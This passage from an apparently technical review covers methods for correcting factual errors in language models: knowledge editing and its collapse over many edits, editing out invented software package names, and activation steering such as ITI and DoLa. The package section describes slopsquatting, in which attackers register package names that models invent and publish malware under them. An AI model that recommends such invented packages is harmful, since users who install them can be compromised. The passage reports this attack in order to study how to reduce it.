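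Other researchers report much less damage from a single edit because they test it with questions about subjects other than the edited one. Yang and colleagues, for example, follow the edit about Grete Stern's husband with a question about a clock tower in London. A ROME edit inserts the new vector whenever the edited subject's name appears, whatever the question, so it can affect other answers about that subject. The difference between testing the same subject and testing other subjects probably also explains why GRACE left unrelated answers untouched in Yang and colleagues' experiments but kept the fewest answers of any method on Llama 2 7B in HalluEditBench.

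This could easily cancel out the benefit of a correction. Suppose an edit has a 60% chance of correcting one answer, and the model already gives three right answers about the same subject. If 60% of those change to wrong answers, the edit gains 0.6 right answers on average and loses 1.8. The loss may be smaller, because the locality score counts every change equally, including changes from wrong to right.

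In the robustness test, models corrected with GRACE or in-context editing, which leave the original weights unchanged, often stopped giving the corrected answer when the user objected to it. With in-context editing, the correction and the objection are each just a sentence in the prompt. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B mostly kept corrections that ROME or MEMIT had written into the weights, but Llama 2 7B did not hold corrections under any method. The right reply in this test is always "Yes", so a model that answered "Yes" to everything would get a perfect score.

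### What happens after many edits

A developer who corrects errors as users report them has to edit the same model repeatedly. Yang and colleagues simulated this by making 1,000 corrections from QAEdit, one after another. They included WISE, a 2024 method that stores edits in a separate memory module. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, with the model writing its own answers. The single-edit results cover more questions than the 1,000 used for successive edits.

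| Method | Errors corrected, single edits | Errors corrected, after 1,000 edits | Score on unrelated questions, after 1,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FT-M | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| WISE | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |

After 1,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, the model could answer almost no questions, even ones unrelated to the edits. With FT-M, it kept some corrections but could answer almost nothing else. GRACE preserved the unrelated answers but corrected almost no errors. Across all three models in the experiment, the average share of errors corrected was 9.3%.

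Yang and colleagues examined how the failure develops by using MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, retesting every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch worked well at first but deteriorated quickly as they added more batches. Later batches worked less well from the start.

Small disturbances are enough to cause this. If each new edit had a 1% chance of breaking a given earlier one, the earlier edit would have only a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 more (0.99⁵⁰⁰). ROME and MEMIT protect old keys, but not those of earlier edits, and their estimate of the old keys probably becomes less accurate as edits accumulate. Yang and colleagues used a corrected version of the ROME software, so the original version's known fault of calculating keys inconsistently does not explain their result.

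MEMIT's earlier success with 10,000 edits came from making them all at once. It also did best in Yang and colleagues' tests when it made all its edits in one batch, although no method corrected as many as 30% of 1,000 errors at any batch size. A developer using MEMIT would therefore do better to keep a list of corrections and apply the whole list to the original weights each time it grows.

Researchers have tried to prevent the damage by protecting more of what the model has stored, as AlphaEdit does. Liu and colleagues independently tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They added AlphaEdit's protection for earlier edits to the other methods. Their comparison includes AdaEdit, NAMET and PRUNE, three methods from 2025 for long series or large numbers of edits. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave exactly the inserted answer.

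| Method | CounterFact | Wiki-Counterfact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT, with earlier edits protected | 98.2% | 77.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 65.4% |
| AdaEdit | 97.4% | 73.9% |
| NAMET | 98.4% | 78.3% |
| PRUNE | 97.8% | 78.0% |

MEMIT does about as well as the newer methods when earlier edits are protected. This suggests that much of the forgetting comes from leaving those edits unprotected, and that a simple change to the calculation can prevent it. However, the comparison with Yang and colleagues' near-zero results is not controlled, because Liu and colleagues used larger batches and different facts. They also scored only the tokens of the answer, ignoring anything the model added afterwards.

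They also did not measure damage to unrelated knowledge, which AlphaEdit's restriction is meant to prevent. Fang and colleagues' own results showed some of this damage at 2,000 edits. Together with the failure that Suresh and Hariharan saw by 5,000 edits, this suggests that AlphaEdit delays the collapse but does not prevent it.

Even a single edit can substantially lower a model's scores on general benchmarks, according to earlier work cited by Huang and colleagues. Developers should therefore repeat tests of general ability after every round of edits, even a small one.

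### Errors nobody has found

Editing facts one at a time cannot correct an error that nobody has found, because each edit needs a correct answer to write into the model. This holds for a case like Adam Kalai's birthday, but the limit is less restrictive than it first appears.

ROME calculates an edit from the new answer without using the old one, so a developer could write in facts from a database without checking which ones the model already knows. But making many edits damages the model, so it is important not to edit facts it can already recall.

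Developers can also find errors automatically. Huang and colleagues found more than 12,000 per model by comparing answers with Wikidata. That is more than twice the number of edits at which AlphaEdit had largely failed, even though the errors came from only 26 topics. A developer who has the database could instead look up the relevant fact and use in-context editing, which did better than ROME and MEMIT on every HalluEditBench measure except robustness.

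Databases are also likely to have gaps where the model does. A birthday that appears once in the training text may appear in no database, so checking against Wikidata will miss many errors about obscure subjects, though it will find many about well-documented ones.

The argument would be weaker if edits reliably carried over to related facts, because correcting one fact could then fix dozens of answers that nobody had checked. Current methods mostly fail to do this, but better methods might succeed.

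Someone who knows that a model's answer is wrong, but not what the right answer is, could in principle edit the model to say "I don't know" instead. For Kalai's birthday, that would replace three different false dates. But each such edit would correct only one question, and someone would have to notice the error first. To correct errors that nobody has noticed, an edit has to change something that many wrong answers share, as researchers have tried to do with invented software packages.

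## Editing out a whole class of errors: invented software packages

Programmers install packages, ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Chatbots that write code often recommend packages, some of which do not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples. Commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they named and open models 21.7%. The invented packages had 205,474 different names.

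Anyone can upload a package to these registries. An attacker can ask a model common programming questions, collect the package names it invents, publish malicious code under one of them, and wait for the model to recommend it to someone else. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attack is easier because models repeat invented names, 58% of which came up again within ten runs. A researcher named Lanyado showed that people install such packages when he published a harmless one under the invented name "huggingface-cli". According to the security firm Aikido, it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the install command into its own public instructions.

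Newer models still make this error. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models from four leading developers in April 2026 and found that they invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in the study, at least one of them with malware.

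### A boundary to move instead of a fact to rewrite

Package names are easier to check than birthdays because a program can look each one up in the registry. Researchers can therefore label thousands of answers without knowing the right answer to any question.

Correcting invented package names also differs from editing a fact, because a request for packages has many acceptable answers and no subject like the Space Needle whose stored location an editor could replace. One answer can also mix real and invented names. When asked for packages that work with the tools of the weather centre ECMWF, Llama 3.1 8B suggested "cffi" and "iris", which are on PyPI, and "ecmwfr", which is not. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore use a method called BOUND to try to improve the model's ability to tell real names from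 invented ones.

Some models seem to contain the knowledge this requires. In the 2024 experiments, DeepSeek Coder was good at identifying its own invented packages when asked about them, but CodeLlama tended to classify every package as valid.

Automatic checks can mistake real modules for invented ones. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that earlier evaluations had counted modules such as "os" and "json" as invented because they come with Python and are not listed on PyPI. This inflated Python error rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. Liu and colleagues count a package as valid only if PyPI has a release from before the model's knowledge cutoff. This rule excludes names that attackers registered later, but taken literally it also excludes Python's own modules. If they did not correct for this,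 BOUND trained the models to avoid some valid recommendations.

### How BOUND edits a model

The researchers first sample five answers to each prompt and sort the packages into valid and invented ones. They then run the unedited model on the prompt and take the score it gives to each possible next token at the start of the answer. From these they compute a risk score:

*R* = LSE(scores of tokens from invented names) − λ × LSE(scores of tokens from valid names)

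LSE (log-sum-exp) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores. If λ is 1, *R* is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. For example, if the model gives a total probability of 40% to the invented names' tokens and 20% to the valid names' tokens, *R* is log 2, about 0.69. *R* covers only the beginning of the answer, so it cannot distinguish a real name from an invented one that starts with the same token, as many names beginning with "py" may do.

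BOUND next looks for the tables of weights that affect *R* most. Each layer has seven candidates, four in attention and three in the MLP, which makes 224 in Llama 3.1 8B. The sensitivity of a table is

*s* = average of |*w* × ∂*R*/∂*w*| over all its weights *w*

Each product estimates how much setting that weight to zero would change *R*. BOUND averages *s* over many prompts and selects the five tables with the highest averages. ROME and MEMIT edit only MLP layers, but Liu and colleagues include attention because recommending a package also depends on understanding the task.

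BOUND then adds a LoRA adapter, a pair of narrow matrices *A* and *B*, to each selected table *W*, which changes the table's output for an input *h* from *Wh* to

*Wh* + 2*BAh*

*A* compresses the input to eight numbers and *B* expands them again. Training adjusts only these matrices, to minimise

1.0 × *L*(valid) + 0.15 × *L*(invented) + 0.03 × *L*(keep)

- *L*(valid) is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a list of the valid packages. Minimising it makes the model more likely to write that list.
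- *L*(invented) is the average of −log(1 − *p*) over the invented names, where *p* is the model's probability of giving that name at the start of its list. A name with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the average, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01, so training concentrates on the names the model is most likely to produce.
- *L*(keep) measures how far the edited model's next-token predictions have moved from the original's, both on prompts about the valid packages and on the original request.

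On average, training takes 83 seconds and the adapters take up 731 kilobytes.

### Results on new prompts and new tasks

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they kept only the prompts where at least three of five sampled answers contained an invented package. They drew four sets of 50 prompts, made a separate edited model with each set, and tested on the remaining 409 to 934 prompts. The table shows results on these unseen prompts, averaged over the three models. Full fine-tuning trains all the weights on the valid answers. DINM is an editing method designed to make models less toxic.

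| Method | Answers with an invented package | Invented share of packages named | Answers with a valid package |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 85.7% | 44.2% | 80.5% |
| BOUND | 31.1% | 15.3% | 82.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.8% | 27.5% | 78.9% |
| DINM | 35.8% | 23.6% | 47.0% |
| ROME | 31.8% | 31.5% | 22.0% |
| MEMIT | 77.4% | 41.4% | 80.6% |

With BOUND, training on 50 requests improved the answers to hundreds of other requests, which edits to single facts mostly fail to do. Qwen3 had the largest drop in the share of invented packages, from 45.6% to 9.3%, but its share of answers with a valid package also fell, from 79.9% to 74.3%.

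The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. On 100 of the unseen prompts, the researchers asked for "pip install" commands, which install Python packages, and the share of invented packages fell from 33.4% to 22.0%. When they asked for working code, it fell only from 26.2% to 22.8%, a relative reduction of 12.8%. For DeepSeek Coder, the one model in the group that was built for programming, it fell from 26.4% to 25.4%.

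Measurement error may partly explain the weak result. The name in an import statement can differ from the package's name on PyPI, so Liu and colleagues used the unedited model to translate between them, and any name it invented would count against BOUND. But the result also raises doubts about their claim that BOUND learns a transferable distinction between real and invented names. The edit may mostly have changed how the models write lists of packages. It may also have suppressed particular invented names that recur across prompts. Testing on prompts whose invented names never appeared in the edit set would help separate these explanations.

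### How ROME reached zero

Invented packages appear in about the same share of answers with ROME as with BOUND (31.8% and 31.1%). On DeepSeek Coder, ROME's share is lower, at 10.9% against 17.1%, but only 20% of its answers include a valid package, compared with 89% for BOUND.

The results for install commands on Llama 3.1 8B are more extreme.

| Method | Answers with an invented package | Invented share of packages named | Answers with a valid package |
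| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 57.6% | 34.5% | 66.0% |
| BOUND | 38.3% | 24.9% | 76.8% |
| MEMIT | 56.5% | 33.5% | 67.9% |
| DINM | 0.05% | 25.0% | 0% |
| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After the ROME edits, the test detected no packages, real or invented. The invented share is then zero divided by zero, which Liu and colleagues define as zero. A paper that reported only the first two columns could present this result as a complete success.

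DINM's 25% is also an artefact. Four edited models gave 500 answers each, so 0.05% of the total is one answer. One model evidently named an invented package once and no valid ones, which made its invented share 100%. The other three named no packages and scored zero, so the average is 25%.

On the original recommendation task, ROME made Llama name far fewer packages without making it any better at choosing real ones. Only 15.9% of answers contained an invented package and 1.5% a valid one, so at least 82% of answers named no package. Among the packages Llama did name, 43% were invented, the same share as before the edit.

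This is not a fair test of ROME as a way to correct facts. ROME needs a subject and a new answer, but the researchers gave it a whole programming request and a list of packages. They also used 50 requests to edit each model, which is more edits than ROME handles well.

Full fine-tuning failed differently. On the recommendation task, the fine-tuned Llama still named a valid package in 83% of its answers to unseen prompts. It may have learned to write bare lists, which a script searching for install commands would miss. We therefore can't tell from its score of zero whether it still invents packages. Testing only in the training format would have missed this failure.

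### What each part of BOUND contributes

The researchers removed one part of BOUND at a time and tested on 100 unseen prompts per model.

| Version | Invented share of packages named | Answers with a valid package |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete BOUND | 15.1% | 82.5% |
| Five random tables of weights | 21.5% | 73.0% |
| Without *L*(valid) | 3.3% | 15.1% |
| Without *L*(invented) | 56.5% | 45.4% |
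| Without *L*(keep) | 56.4% | 40.0% |

Choosing which tables to edit by their sensitivity helps, but editing random tables still cuts the share of invented packages from 44% in the unedited models to about half that. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the training objective. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that tracing where a fact is stored added little to the success of an edit.

The version without *L*(valid) has the lowest invented share of all, again because output largely stops. On Qwen3, it named no packages.

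The last two rows are harder to explain, because both versions did worse than the unedited models. Full fine-tuning also lacks these two terms, yet it lowered the share of invented packages. The training settings may suit only the complete combination, in which case each term matters less than the table suggests.

Editing had little effect on scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The share solved at the first attempt changed by −1.4 percentage points for DeepSeek Coder, −1.4 for Qwen3 and +0.6 for Llama, which is about two problems at most. But these problems mostly ask for short, self-contained functions, so a model could stop using helpful packages without its score falling much.

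### Valid packages that don't help

A model that answered every request with "numpy", a real package for numerical work, would get a perfect score on all three of BOUND's measures. Djire and colleagues propose a measure that would detect this. For each request, they compile a set of real packages whose descriptions resemble that of the package behind the request, then score how many of the model's suggestions are in the set and how much of the set they cover. An empty answer scores zero. In their experiments on methods that change how a model picks its next token, one method reduced both real and invented packages in generated code, and others caused two DeepSeek models to make almost no useful suggestions. Nobody seems to have applied the measure to BOUND.

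The choice of prompts also limits what BOUND's package tests can show. The model usually failed on all of these requests before the edit, so the tests cannot show whether the edit spoils answers that were already good. None of the prompts was designed to include an invented package name, either. Djire and colleagues found that such prompts raised the share of invented packages in Mistral 7B's answers from 8–25%, depending on the programming language, to 47–77%. Large models are vulnerable too. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports that 16 of 17 models, including the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, complied with a request to use a nonexistent npm package.

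### Similar attempts

There appears to be no independent replication of BOUND, but other researchers have tried to remove the same errors by retraining. In the 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder on answers with the invented packages filtered out. The share of its suggested packages that were invented fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its HumanEval score also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

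*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with Adaptive Unlearning. This method trains all the weights and, like BOUND, reinforces valid names, suppresses invented ones and keeps the rest of the text stable. Throughout training, it generates new answers and rewords prompts so that the model does not just learn to avoid particular names on particular prompts. In a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, the share of invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average score on coding tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%. In a 16-billion-weight model, the share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding average dropped from 77.4% to 73.2%.

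These figures look better than BOUND's, but the test was easier in one respect because its 40 prompts were rewordings of the 20 training prompts, whereas BOUND's test prompts were different requests. The experiments support combining the two kinds of training. On the smaller model, reinforcing valid names alone left 12.1% invented, and suppressing invented names alone left 12.4%.

Outside programming, *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce invented citations by scaling down particular neurons. The output kept the required format in every case, which rules out garbled text, but a correctly formatted answer can still omit real references along with invented ones.

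All of these methods need an automatic way to label answers, which exists for packages and citations but not for most factual claims. Where a registry is available, a developer can also use it to check names while the model is running. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system that allows the model to write only valid package names in install commands. This should work better than an edit that leaves 15% of names invented on difficult prompts. Editing is more useful when people run a model without such a check. Neither approach makes a package safe to install, because an attacker may have registered the name before the developer copied the registry's list.

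## Steering activations to recall more facts or give truer answers

Steering a model's activations adds no facts to the model, but it can produce more right answers when the model has stored a fact and fails to recall it. GPT-5 had stored but failed to recall about a third of the WikiProfile facts when it answered without thinking. Steering could also help with questions nobody has checked, because the operator does not have to supply the answers.

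Some researchers look for the step at which recall fails and try to repair it. Others look for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, then shift the model's activations toward the true side on every question. Most of the evidence concerns the second approach.

### Where recall fails

According to Geva and colleagues, when a model recalls a fact, early MLP layers add what the weights associate with the subject, and later attention heads pick out the attribute that completes the sentence. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, investigated which of these steps fails when a model gives a wrong answer. They ran about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "The capital city of France is", through Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. For each error, they converted the output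 of every MLP layer at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary. If the right answer did not reach the top 1% in any layer, they concluded that the MLP layers had not supplied it. Otherwise, they concluded that the attention heads had failed to select it.

By this test, selection failed in 78% of Llama 2's errors and 70% of Pythia's, but in only 33% of GPT-J's. These shares are probably too high, because the right answer can reach the top 1% of the vocabulary in an MLP layer by chance. For Llama 2, the top 1% is 320 tokens, and the answer has to rank among them in only one of 32 layers. If its rank were random and independent in each layer, it would do so at least once 28% of the time (1 − 0.99³²).

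A second experiment supports dividing the errors into these two types. The researchers added noise to the subject's name until the model preferred the right answer to its original wrong one, then swapped single activations between the noisy and ordinary runs to see which mattered. Early MLP outputs mattered most for the errors they had attributed to missing information, and late attention outputs mattered most for the selection failures. In the selection failures, the subject was also more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia would fit this pattern.

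They repaired each model by fine-tuning its weights on questions it had got wrong. They added terms to the training objective to encourage MLP outputs that favour the right answer and attention outputs that favour it over the wrong one. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the fine-tuned Llama 2 correctly answered 47.6% of reworded versions of the questions it had missed and kept 95.5% of its earlier right answers. Ordinary fine-tuning corrected 41.8% and kept 82.3%. The extra terms evidently help, but the training data contained the answers, so the method could have added missing facts to the weights instead of making stored ones easier to recall.

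### A second pass through the early layers

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected questions like this on which six open models answered each half correctly but got the combination wrong, so the models had stored both facts.

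The researchers found that "John Lennon" usually becomes readable from the activations at "Imagine" in the early layers, while the final answer becomes readable at the last word only in the middle and upper layers. They suggest that a model sometimes works out the intermediate name too late, after the layers that store facts about that person. In Llama 3 8B, the name first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. In two of the six models, however, the name became readable slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

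Their intervention, back-patching, gives the early layers another chance:

1. Run the prompt and save the residual stream vector at one word position in a later layer.
2. Run the prompt again, and put the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there.

A vector that already represents Lennon then passes through the layers that may store who his wife was. The method needs no training and no information from outside the model.

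Back-patching produced the right answer to between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the word position. At the last word, it corrected 47% for Llama 3 8B and 58% for Llama 3 70B. These are upper bounds, because the researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and they had to know the answer to recognise it. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would do so for 39% of questions. Neighbouring pairs produce similar outputs, so luck probably explains much less than that. Counting how often the patches produce a particular wrong answer, such as the name of another singer's wife, would give a better estimate of the effect of luck.

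Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved every answer the models already got right. This is weak evidence that the method is harmless, because an answer counted as preserved if at least one pair of layers kept it, and moving a vector to a neighbouring layer changes little. The researchers say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which layers to use. They expect step-by-step reasoning to work far better.

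*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) instead argues that the early layers recall the second fact too weakly, and that the patched vector produces the same gains by making them more likely to recall it. Under both explanations, another pass through the early layers can help, but neither gives a rule for choosing the layers.

A simpler experiment suggests that many recall failures happen at the first word of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes giving models the first token of the right answer as a cue. With the cue, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 60% of the errors it could also correct by thinking, meaning that at least one of 16 reasoned attempts was right, and 27% of the errors it never corrected by thinking. The cue gives away part of the answer, as teacher forcing does in tests of edited models, and the 27% roughly indicates how often the model can guess the rest. If the first word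 is the main obstacle, a small change to the activations at that point might be enough, but it would have to favour the right word without anyone knowing what that word is.

Most current work on getting models to recall stored facts does not modify activations directly. *From Storage to Access* (2026) divides existing methods into two groups: prompting the model to write intermediate text, and using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

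### Inference-Time Intervention

Steering activations towards truth in general avoids having to choose different layers for each question. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, usually called ITI, in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They developed it using LLaMA-7B, a small open model that Meta released in early 2023, and TruthfulQA, the benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

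They first joined each TruthfulQA question to its true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled pairs. They ran the pairs through the model and saved the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of new pairs correctly.

ITI then keeps the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in the paper's preferred setting. For each head, it subtracts the average output on false answers from the average output on true answers to get the head's truthful direction, θ. As the model generates each new token, ITI adds a multiple of θ to the head's output.

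Let *z*ₕ be the output of head *h*, and let *Q*ₕ be the table of weights that converts it into a vector for the residual stream. The attention heads in a layer normally contribute

*a* = Σ *Q*ₕ*z*ₕ

and ITI changes this to

*a* = Σ *Q*ₕ(*z*ₕ + ασₕθₕ)

σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's output along its truthful direction, so α sets the strength of the push in standard deviations. For heads outside the chosen group, θₕ is zero. Strengths of 15 to 20 worked best, which moves each chosen head far outside its usual range in that direction.

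The added term is the same for every question, so a developer can calculate it once for each layer and store it in the weights as a constant. The model then runs at its normal speed.

The table compares several directions on LLaMA-7B, each at its best strength. The combined score is the share of answers judged true multiplied by the share judged informative. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

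| Direction added | Combined score | True answers | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 |
| Random | 31.2% | 32.3% | 2.19 |
| The probe's own weights | 34.8% | 36.3% | 2.21 |
| Difference between averages (ITI) | 42.3% | 45.1% | 2.41 |

The random direction had almost no effect, which is good evidence that ITI does more than disrupt the model. The control is imperfect because the random direction also disturbed ordinary text much less than ITI did. The rise in loss from 2.16 to 2.41 means the model gave the actual next token about 22% less probability on geometric average.

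When Li and colleagues limited each method to 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, ITI scored 43.5%, while the simpler method of putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%. Using both scored 51.4%.

ITI produced larger gains on two early chatbots built from LLaMA. Alpaca's combined score doubled, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Vicuna's rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, while its share of true answers rose more, from 55.6% to 88.6%. Those figures imply that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, so part of Vicuna's gain in truthfulness came from giving fewer informative answers. Stronger steering also made LLaMA-7B answer "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain strength its combined score fell.

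The probes classified answers about 40 points more accurately than the model wrote them, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model has information it does not express. But as with the probe that picked Volvo over BMW, classifying an answer that someone else has supplied is easier than producing it. TruthfulQA also suits steering that gives the model a general push toward the truth. The model has probably read both the myth about cracking one's knuckles and its correction, so steering only has to make the correction more likely. A question about an obscure person's birthday has no popular myth to steer the model away from.

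Without any retuning, ITI raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The first two tests compared the probability the model gave to the true answer with the probability it gave to a plausible falsehood written by GPT-4, so the model did not have to write an answer. Random guessing would score 50% on these tests, so ITI brought the model only about level with chance on Natural Questions.

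### Contrasting early and late layers

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) aims to favour facts without looking for a truthful direction. Its method, Decoding by Contrasting Layers, compares the model's final prediction of the next token with the prediction it would make if it stopped at an earlier layer. It uses this comparison to choose tokens and does not edit the activations. The rationale is that later layers add factual knowledge, so a token whose probability rises in those layers is more likely to be factual.

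If *q*ₙ(*w*) is the probability of token *w* after the last layer and *q*ₘ(*w*) is its probability after the earlier one, DoLa scores the token as

score(*w*) = log *q*ₙ(*w*) − log *q*ₘ(*w*)

and converts the scores back into probabilities. It excludes any token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the highest. Without this rule, a token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would beat every sensible choice. At each step, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones, within a range that the developer chooses on test questions.

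Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington state. An early layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 40% and "Olympia" 5%, and the last layer gives them 40% and 30%. The model would normally answer "Seattle", which is wrong. DoLa divides each word's last-layer probability by its early-layer probability, which gives 1 for "Seattle" and 6 for "Olympia", so "Olympia" gets 86% of the probability the two share.

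The researchers tested DoLa on four sizes of the original LLaMA and used another model to judge the written answers to TruthfulQA. All figures are percentages before and after applying DoLa.

| Model | True | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
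| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

With DoLa, the share of LLaMA-33B's answers that were both true and informative rose by 17 points, while the share that were true fell by 6. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true, and the original model gave that reply to 38% of the questions. For example, it gave that reply when asked about the effects of red shoes. With DoLa, it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, and the judge marked that answer false.

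Treating those replies as refusals gives a clearer picture, with coverage (*C*) and selective error (*R*) defined as before.

| LLaMA-33B | True | False | Declined | *C* | *R* | *C* × *R* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 61.9% | 61% | 37.5% |
| With DoLa | 48.2 | 43.6 | 8.2 | 91.8% | 47% | 43.6% |

DoLa almost doubled the number of true answers and made each attempt more likely to be right, but the model also gave more false answers in total. If a right answer earns one point, DoLa improves the score unless a wrong answer loses more than about 3.9 points. Someone who only wanted fewer false statements would prefer the original model. With DoLa, the other three models gave fewer false answers and more informative ones.

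These scores are not directly comparable with those for ITI. Li and colleagues multiply the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative answers, whereas Chuang and colleagues appear to count the individual answers that were both. With the multiplication method, LLaMA-33B's score would rise from 43% to 52%, rather than from 31.7% to 49.1%. Huang warns more generally against ranking methods by the size of gains reported in separate papers.

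### Newer models and ordinary questions

DoLa's gains mostly disappear on later models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten models from seven families in *Steering off Course*. They also found that the original scoring of the multiple-choice questions was flawed, because it added up raw DoLa scores over an answer's tokens without first converting them into probabilities. This can favour an answer because of its length.

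In the table, the first measure is how often the model ranks a true answer highest, and the second is the share of probability it gives to true answers. For each model, the researchers chose the DoLa settings that did best on the first measure.

| Model | True answer ranked first | Probability on true answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B, original scoring | 26% → 32% | 41% → 64% |
| LLaMA 7B, corrected scoring | 26% → 32% | 41% → 52% |
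| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 37% → 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 32% | 48% → 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 49% → 49% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% → 35% | 56% → 56% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 63% → 46% |

Only LLaMA 7B and Pythia improved substantially. On FACTOR, a test in which models choose the factually correct ending to a news passage, Pythia's accuracy fell from 51% to 48%.

Da Silva and colleagues trace the failure to DoLa's main assumption. In the models they examined, right and wrong answers both have low probabilities in the early layers and then rise at the same layer. If "Seattle" rises from 4% to 40% while "Olympia" rises from 3% to 30%, both rise tenfold, so the contrast between layers favours neither. The researchers did not repeat the test with written answers, because OpenAI had withdrawn the models that judged them. Their results therefore do not show whether DoLa still makes newer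 models more informative.

Yu and colleagues tested DoLa on written answers to Natural Questions to compare it with their own method. DoLa corrected 17% to 27% of the models' errors but lost 28% to 34% of the answers they had previously got right. Huang proposes reporting these two figures as a repair rate and a harm rate. For Llama 2, the rates were 27.0% and 30.4%, so a model that already answered more than 47% of such questions correctly would get worse overall. The repair rate is probably too high, because the researchers had reworded the missed questions, and rewording alone can produce a right answer. Five examples in the prompt corrected 27.5% of the errors and lost only 8.3% of the right answers.

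Later work on ITI has tried to choose attention heads better and to steer only when needed. *REAL* (2025) reports that a better choice of heads raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 57% to 81% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the share of informative answers from 26% to 40%. The judge, GPT-5 mini, still rated most answers uninformative.

*Steering When Necessary* (2025) uses a classifier and steering vectors learned from TruthfulQA. With Llama 2 7B Chat, this method scored higher on Natural Questions and TriviaQA than the unmodified model and ITI. The paper concludes that the vectors capture "general real-world truth features". The results don't fully support this conclusion, because both datasets were in multiple-choice form.

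*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested that general truth direction directly and found the opposite result. It compared directions learned from particular kinds of statement with a direction shared by all of them. On verified SimpleQA questions, most of the specific directions strengthened an 8-billion-weight Llama model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, but the shared direction weakened it. The paper suggests that the shared direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The effects were largest where the model was already most confident. If that includes questions on which it already preferred the right answer, steering helps least on the questions where it could change the model's answer.

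The right steering strength also varies between models. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), adding a truth direction made models switch their labels for statements between true and false in nearly all cases. Mistral and Qwen models generally needed stronger steering than LLaMA and SmolLM models, and Qwen's labels were still hard to switch on some datasets. Developers therefore have to retune the method for each model. The experiment shows that the direction controls the label, but this control does not by itself make a model more accurate, because it can also make the model label true statements as false.

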